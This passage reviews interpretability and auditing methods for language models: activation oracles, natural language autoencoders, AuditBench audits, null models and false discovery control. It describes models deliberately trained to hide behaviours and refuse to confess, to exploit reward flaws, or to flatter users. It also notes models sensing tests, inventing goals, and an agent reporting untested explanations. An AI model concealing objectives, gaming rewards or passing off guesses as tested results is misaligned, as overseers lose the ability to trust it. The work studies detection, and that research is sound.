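Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of these results understate what oracles can do. Oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, so their accuracy is near chance, but they may still give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. As with the lie detector whose alarm threshold was in the wrong place, the oracle's probabilities separated the cases much better than its answers did.

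This can't explain all the poor results, because Jakkli's team also reported an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 for sycophancy. But ranking might have revealed a difference between the matched puzzles that didn't show up in the yes-or-no verdicts.

Ranking also requires cases to compare. If an auditor asks one question about one model and the oracle answers "No", that may only be because the oracle tends to answer "No". To interpret the answer, the auditor has to know how probable "Yes" is for cases known to have the property and for cases known to lack it.

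Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. Many of the original questions were about prompt details that the activations might not contain, which may have taught the oracle to guess. For the new set, a language model split another model's reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part. The answers had to be hard to infer from the first part's text but plausibly present in its activations. This change raised the oracle's score on the team's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. The improved oracles were less vague but still often made things up. Because the new questions are meant to be answerable, they give an oracle little practice at rejecting a question.

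The third proposal is to ask each question several times and keep only answers on which the samples agree. On the Taboo task, the oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least 80% of ten samples to agree left answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. The filter therefore left correct answers for about 18% of all items.

Every model in the Taboo task has a secret word, so this precision may not carry over to models without one. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be false. For example, an oracle that answered "the number 10" to every sum would always pass the filter.

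An oracle's failure to report something is no more reliable as evidence that the activations lack it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word, expecting them to become experts on those models. For models trained only to play Taboo by giving hints, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same word only 35%. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it. One possible reason is that the word was present in all the activations during training, so detecting it never helped the oracle answer a question.

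### Descriptions without a question

A *natural language autoencoder* removes the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The reconstructor then tries to recover the activation from that text alone, and training minimizes the average error:

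$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The team's autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The team later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They point out that if they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle could have taken its answer from the question, a hint the verbalizer did not have.

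But the training still contains an assumption. The verbalizer first learns to imitate descriptions by another Claude model, which read snippets of text and described what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness". The verbalizer's prompt also calls for four or five pieces of description for every activation, however little there is to describe.

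Many of the resulting claims are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about theme, but only 28% of those about names and 24% of those about other details. Claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore looks for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirms anything important by other means. They could check only claims about the text, but the most important claims are about the model's thinking, which nobody can check directly.

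A later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that reconstruction provides very little check on whether a description is true, even though a false description might be expected to make the activation harder to recover. The experiment compared an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one that started from deliberately false descriptions. By the end of training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but only 7.6% of the first one's claims about the text were true, and 0.7% of the second one's. The ordinary autoencoder's share of true claims had fallen from 21% at the start of training.

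One explanation is that both kinds of description usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of the description about the end of the text did almost as well, explaining 67% of the variance. The reconstruction may therefore depend mostly on a few accurate words. The experiment used one small model and relatively little data, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more truthful descriptions. But that autoencoder explained only about 61% of the variance, so a better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean a more truthful description.

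Other methods now withhold the researcher's question too. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which aims to reduce false readings, hides it from the model that reads the activation.

Fraser-Taliente's team did include a comparison that could give a negative answer when they studied whether Claude privately recognized that it was being tested. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any of them mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

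With only 50 coding sessions, the true rate there could be as high as about 14%, so evaluations with rates just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Better evidence is that measured awareness generally fell when the team made the test prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested.

### Audits in which every model has a hidden behaviour

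The same team gave the autoencoder to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates another model by questioning it and using tools. The agent had to explain the misbehaviour of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. It succeeded more often with the autoencoder than without it. But the test included only this model, which did have a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

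The main benchmark for such audits, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An auditing agent questions each model, then submits up to ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them matches the implanted behaviour.

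Every model in the benchmark has a quirk. The agent's instructions state that "there IS a specific quirk" and urge it to keep searching even after it thinks it has found one. An agent that names the right behaviour gets full marks even if it also names nine that the model doesn't have.

This is a reasonable way to compare tools, which is the benchmark's purpose. Agents succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% when a second model also generated raw text prompts for the target to continue. Activation oracles helped with some models, but tools that read or alter activations made results slightly worse on average for the models with the stricter training against confession. The scores don't measure how often an agent would accuse a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a sign of this problem when they tried to make models more honest by altering their activations.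 The models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on false leads.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors raised false alarms in a UK AI Security Institute exercise that included benign models. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) found that an auditor reported a hidden policy almost as often in a clean model as in an altered one.

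### Newer audits with clean models

Practice in 2026 was mixed. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned. It uses AuditBench's 56 models and counts a success if any of ten predictions is right. *WaXup* (November 2026) also tests self-reports on 56 AuditBench models, all of which have a hidden behaviour. A fluent self-report needs independent evidence, as Claude's account of how it adds does. Here, that evidence includes the method's output for a model with no hidden behaviour.

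Other studies included clean cases. *CANARY* (2026) tested a detector of harmful fine-tuning on models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, a harmless persona or random tokens. The detector found no signal in the harmless-persona and random-token models, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new models on the outputs of AuditBench models to see whether the new ones would confess more readily. They allowed their auditor to conclude that there was no hidden behaviour and, as a control, repeated the training with outputs from a model that had none. The control showed that a model pressed to name a goal often invents one, such as keeping users engaged. An invented goal can look like a confession if it resembles a behaviour on the auditor's list.

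*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of controls. The method fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the weights change, typically 3–25%. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly. The score is the strength of the behaviour after this limited training divided by its strength after unrestricted training. The auditor compares this score with that of a model believed to lack the behaviour, or with the same model's scores for unrelated behaviours.

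An earlier search found prompts that made one Qwen model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the model scored 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method can therefore return a low score when a behaviour seems to be absent.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the behaviour, though. Kane's team trained one model to do only part of a task but behave normally in most situations. When they compared it with four models that had other hidden behaviours, limited training didn't bring out this laziness in any of the five, including the one that had it. The method also requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour in advance, and the team have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

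### Limiting false discoveries

Auditors of a new commercial model may have no clean copy to compare it with, and they often want to search for behaviours that nobody has thought of. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, adapt the kind of correction that removed the dead salmon's brain activity. In their November paper, a behaviour is a statistical claim about a model's outputs, such as "more than 20% of its summaries of famous novels are longer than 100 words". The corresponding null hypothesis is that the claim is false. If $R$ is the set of behaviours a search reports and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set whose null hypotheses are true, the false discovery rate is

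$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\mathcal{N} \cap R|}{\max(|R|,\, 1)}\right]$$

If a search reports ten behaviours and four of them aren't real, its false discovery proportion for that run is 0.4. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over runs. In the team's experiments, searches driven by language models, including methods taken from AuditBench, had rates between about 0.4 and 0.95.

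The basic remedy separates proposing behaviours from testing them. A language model uses half of the available queries to look for candidates, and the other half provide fresh data for a statistical test of each one. The method turns each p-value into an *e-value*:

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

The researcher picks $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. An e-value is like the money someone has after starting with one dollar and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bettor will have at most a dollar on average, so a large sum is evidence against it. A researcher who keeps collecting data can multiply the e-values from successive batches, so four batches that each have a p-value of 0.01 would give 625.

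The method then reports the behaviours with the $k$ largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

$$\frac{k \cdot E^{[k]}}{K} \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Here $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ is the number of hypotheses allowed for, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. With 20 hypotheses and a limit of 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, while five discoveries need e-values of at least 40 each. The guarantee holds even when the behaviours are related, as flattery and agreeing with mistakes might be.

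With this protection, the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. The basic method also requires choosing $K$ in advance, and too high a guess makes the standard of evidence needlessly strict. The team's algorithm, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses it actually tested, but it limits how much the search can use earlier results to choose what to test next. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

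If a model has none of the behaviours under test, anything the search reports is false. The false discovery proportion is then 1 if the search reports anything and 0 if it reports nothing, so keeping the false discovery rate below 0.1 means that the search reports a behaviour in such a model in at most one run in ten. An AuditBench agent has no comparable limit, because its instructions don't allow an empty report.

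The guarantee applies to patterns in a model's outputs, whatever causes them. A search may correctly find that a model flatters its users, but the cause could be a hidden goal or training on text in which people flatter each other. The guarantee also doesn't cover an oracle's claim about what a model is thinking, unless someone turns that claim into a prediction about what the model will do.

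## Designing a test that can answer "no such mechanism"

To test a claim about a model's internals, researchers need to know how well their method scores on networks that lack the mechanism and how often it finds the mechanism in networks that have it.

### Comparing a score with null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general procedure in which the researcher first states the queries, the class of explanations and the error measure. In a search for an addition circuit, the queries might cover the model's outputs on 500 sums when everything outside a chosen set of attention heads is ablated. The class might be all sets of up to 20 heads, and the error might be the share of sums on which the circuit and the model disagree. These choices limit what a negative answer can mean. Here it would mean that no set of up to 20 heads reproduces the model's answers under that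 ablation.

The researcher then runs the method on the trained network and records its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. Next comes the same method on $B$ null models, which resemble the trained network but lack the mechanism. If $T_b$ is the score on null model $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the best circuit in the trained network scores 0.80, and the search finds a circuit at least that good in 2 of 99 null models. Then $p = (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03$. If the trained network were another member of the null family, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100 networks, so it would rank in the top three 3% of the time. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself, so the p-value can't be zero.

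The method has to repeat its search in each null model. If we compared the best circuit in the trained network with an arbitrary circuit in a random network, some of the trained network's advantage would come from the search rather than from training.

The number of null models limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 null models the minimum is about 0.048, and with 99 it is 0.01. A researcher who tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of about 0.004 or less, so they need at least 239 null models. This is often feasible, because methods applied after training don't require retraining the network, and some null models require no more than one run of it.

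### Which null model to use

Each kind of null model answers a different question.

| Null model | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights reinitialized | Training contributed to the result |
| One block reinitialized | That block's trained weights contributed |
| Activations rotated at random | The result depends on particular neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The method is not merely fitting noise |
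| Copy saved early in training | The structure developed later |

The test can be meaningless if the null model doesn't match the claim. Rotation mixes the neurons but preserves all the information a linear probe can use. An ordinary linear probe therefore scores the same on every rotated copy, and the formula gives $p = 1$ however strong the signal is. That would be a reasonable result for a claim about individual neurons, but it isn't evidence that the layer lacks the information.

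Some null models are too easy to beat. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied networks trained to solve differential equations and asked whether their activations encode the separate terms of each equation. Every quantity passed when the null was made by shuffling a term's values across points in space and time, because almost any network produces smooth functions and shuffling destroys smoothness. Patil and colleagues therefore used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as nulls. A linear probe recovered the diffusion term of Burgers' equation, which describes waves in a viscous fluid, with an R² of 0.66, while 95% of the null networks scored below 0.08. With 20 null networks for this equation, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.048. The team also made five predictions about three new equations before training networks on them, and all five held,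 which is stronger evidence.

However, shuffling can be the stricter test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) looked for directions that encode which answer option a cue in the prompt favours. For one null, it drew random directions that matched the typical variation in activations, to test whether any such direction would affect the model. For the other, stricter null, it shuffled the options and repeated the fitting, to test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect.

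A null model can also be so strict that almost nothing passes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how much of a direction lies within a small "moral" subspace of a language model's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The null model used random directions matched to the activations' variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounts for 59% of that variation, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.92, which hardly any real direction could have exceeded, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson proposes rescaling the dimensions to equal variance before drawing the random directions.

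### When a null result is evidence of absence

A result that fails to beat a null model could mean that the mechanism is absent or that the test is weak. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. The smallest detectable effect is usually defined as the size at which power reaches 80%. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, this is about 2.8 times the standard error, so an ablation experiment with a standard error of 4 percentage points can reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more.

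A null result can mean little when a test can detect only large effects, as two studies from outside interpretability show. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studies how AI agents recover from faulty tools, found a difference of 0.0 points in a control comparison over 114 pairs, but the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 17 points. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether strategic prompting makes markets of AI traders more accurate. In one setting, the smallest detectable effect was 0.38 and the typical error was 0.28, so the study could have missed a change that eliminated the error.

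A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the size below which an effect would not matter, and then tests the hypothesis that the effect is $\delta$ or more and the hypothesis that it is $-\delta$ or less. If both are rejected, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies within the margin.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, takes this a step further and reports the tightest margin the data support. For an AUROC at or above the chance level of 0.5, that margin is

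$$\delta = \text{AUROC} - 0.5 + z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 at the 5% level. Suppose the AUROC is 0.512 with a standard error of 0.004. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.504 to 0.520, so the result differs significantly from chance. But the margin is only about 0.019, so the effect is also very small. The study had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make trivial effects significant.

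### Positive controls

These calculations cover random error, but a method may also be unable to detect the kind of mechanism present. For example, a linear probe cannot detect whether two neurons agree. Researchers therefore need positive controls, which are networks known to contain the mechanism.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of networks with known circuits. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know which component performs each step. Compiled weights differ from trained ones, which could make the circuits unrealistically easy or hard to find. InterpBench therefore trains transformers to match the compiled ones under interventions and penalizes contributions from outside the circuit. The resulting networks more closely resemble ordinary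 trained ones.

Success on these controls may not carry over to large models. The 84 circuits that Khan and colleagues took from InterpBench average two components each, and a method could find all of them but miss a mechanism spread over hundreds of components. Using few controls also leaves a method's success rate uncertain. If it succeeds on 20 out of 20, its true success rate on similar networks could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

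A positive control from the model under study avoids some of this uncertainty. Reblitz-Richardson tested moral directions that should have overlapped strongly with the moral subspace, using the token just before OLMo-3 begins its answer. They scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score for the direction that controls refusal therefore couldn't show that refusal is separate from morality. Activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlap substantially with a three-dimensional subspace. Reblitz-Richardson found each problem in only one or two models, but other researchers can run the same check with little effort.

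### A candidate circuit that failed

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) reports a more informative negative result. Xu grouped attention heads that tended to focus sharply on the same inputs, set each group's output to zero, and compared the damage with that from five random groups of the same size. In all four tests on two ordinary language models, removing the chosen group did more damage. One of these passes was weak. Removing a loose group of 25 heads in Pythia 1B raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 2.69, compared with an average of 1.47 for random groups.

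The fifth test used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Grouping heads using all the texts revealed no structure, so Xu divided the texts into four sets according to which sub-networks processed them. In one set, the groups matched known types of head with a score of 0.191, where chance is about 0. Ten random divisions of the texts scored at most 0.151. But removing the 22 heads in the candidate group *lowered* the loss, by 0.65 on the texts where the group appeared and by 1.25 on the other texts. Removing random groups lowered it by 0.08 and 0.20.

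Low power can't explain this result, because the effect was large and in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the procedure had detected damage in the other models. The random divisions had tested only whether the heads' joint activity depended on the route, not whether the model needed the heads.

The failure is less clear-cut than Xu suggests, though. On the texts where the group appeared, the model's raw score for the correct next token fell by 1.52. That counts as damage under Xu's criteria, and Xu recommends this score as the main measure, yet Xu writes that none of the three measures showed damage there. The loss is better evidence here because it reflects the token's probability, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. Even so, the result rules out only one group of heads under one kind of ablation. OLMoE may have other circuits for the same texts.

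Xu's positive results need more controls. One group's effect on the loss was 36 standard deviations above the controls' average, but with five controls the formula cannot give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. A p-value of 0.05 would require at least 19 controls.

Xu also tested copies of Pythia saved during training. After 512 steps, some heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no damage, so the attention pattern was present before the model relied on it. After one step, removing the heads that later attend to the start of the text also had no clear effect. The second result is weak evidence that the test can give a negative answer, because an almost untrained model has little ability that removing heads could damage.

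### Four possible reports

A method for finding mechanisms should be able to return any of four reports.

| Report | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Found | One candidate fits well, beats the relevant null models and fits better than incompatible candidates |
| None of this kind | No candidate passes, and the method reliably finds known mechanisms with effects of a stated size |
| More than one | Several incompatible candidates fit equally well |
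| Cannot tell | No candidate passes, but the method could have missed a real mechanism |

Suppose a researcher claims that removing a component lowers accuracy by at least 10 points. An interval of 12 to 20 points for the drop supports the claim, and an interval of −2 to 3 counts against it. An interval of −5 to 18 is inconclusive. If the interval is 2 to 6, the component has some effect, but less than claimed.

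The interval of −2 to 3 would count against the claim about that component, but not against the existence of a mechanism. The component might be one of two pathways that are each sufficient, so that the other compensates when it is lost. Positive controls for the report "none of this kind" should therefore include networks with backup pathways.

Some 2026 papers outside interpretability distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of sycophancy, labels an effect of −7.8 points "unresolved" because its data could rule out only effects beyond 15.2 points in either direction. It reports one confirmed null, within a margin of 4.5 points. *VERITAS* (2026), an automated research system for medical images, labels hypotheses as supported, refuted, underpowered or invalid. It counts a non-significant result from 13 patients,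 with a power of 0.38, as underpowered, while a yes-or-no score would treat it as a correct rejection.

*VERITAS* still refutes hypotheses too easily. It labels a hypothesis refuted when the result isn't significant and the test had at least 80% power to detect the smallest effect of interest. It could therefore label a real effect of that size refuted up to one time in five. An equivalence test at the 5% level would limit this error to one time in twenty.

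### Objections to the statistical approach

Some researchers would rather fix each method's faults than adopt a general statistical framework. *The Dead Salmons* replies that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and comparisons with random networks, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. A new method also needs evidence that it is better than the old one, including evidence of how it behaves on networks without the mechanism.

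The case for leaving exploration alone is stronger, and the paper accepts it for work meant only to generate hypotheses. Exploration becomes a problem when someone reports a pattern found that way as an established mechanism. Leavitt and Morcos, who also value intuition as a starting point, show how to turn it into a testable claim. Their weakest example is the claim that neurons selective for a feature are the "foundation" of a network's function. No experiment can refute this because "foundation" has no clear meaning. A strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, which predicts that removing those combinations will do more damage. The researcher then has to test the prediction on data that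 were not used to form it.

Engineers who care only whether an explanation is useful still need a comparison, since editing randomly chosen components might help just as much. An explanation can also be useful on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that triggers masculine grammar could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Both descriptions predict the model's behaviour on similar text, but only the first implies that the model assigns gender by profession. Telling them apart requires new cases, such as men who are not doctors.

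Preferring the simplest explanation can reduce the number of candidates, but it can't choose between two identical pathways. This preference is also an assumption about the network, which the researcher should state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, given by its own internal computation. If they are right, a researcher left with several incompatible explanations is missing evidence about the network, but should still report them all until that evidence is available.

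Under the framework, researchers can still choose the queries, the explanations or the error measure to favour the answer they want. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges this and asks only that they disclose their choices. Fixing those choices and the pass mark before seeing the results protects better against this bias.

### How far current research follows these practices

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical pass marks in advance. It reports that three of its most useful results came from clear failures to meet those marks. One is that a fast method for estimating the effects of patches ranked the patches in roughly the wrong order near the end of training.

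*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) requires researchers to define a score as an average over stated inputs and interventions, and gives bounds that stay valid if they check the results while the experiment is running. On circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. Such bounds make a score more trustworthy, but a network with random weights might get the same score, so researchers still need null models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the field's standards as still evolving.

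Automated research agents make it easier to require explicit tests. Khan and colleagues built HyVE, an agent that explains circuits one component at a time. It records observations, states a hypothesis, and writes and runs an intervention that could refute it. If the evidence refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, for up to three rounds. After that, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. HyVE has no separate outcome for a component that plays no role, but it can hypothesize that the component plays none.

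The main benchmark doesn't test whether HyVE will report that a component has no role, because every component in it has one. Khan's team also tried an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B that included components that looked important but had little effect under intervention. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE generally distinguished these from the necessary components, and it described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly correctly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it described one correctly and seven incorrectly, often because it mistook a signal correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

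Without a required procedure, an agent may skip the tests. The team gave 31 of the benchmark circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code ran a causal intervention in 15 cases and relied on observation alone in 12. In the other four, it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. It still identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, though it was worse at describing individual components. A benchmark that scores only the final description of the task would not distinguish an explanation the agent tested from one it guessed. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible so that people can review them.
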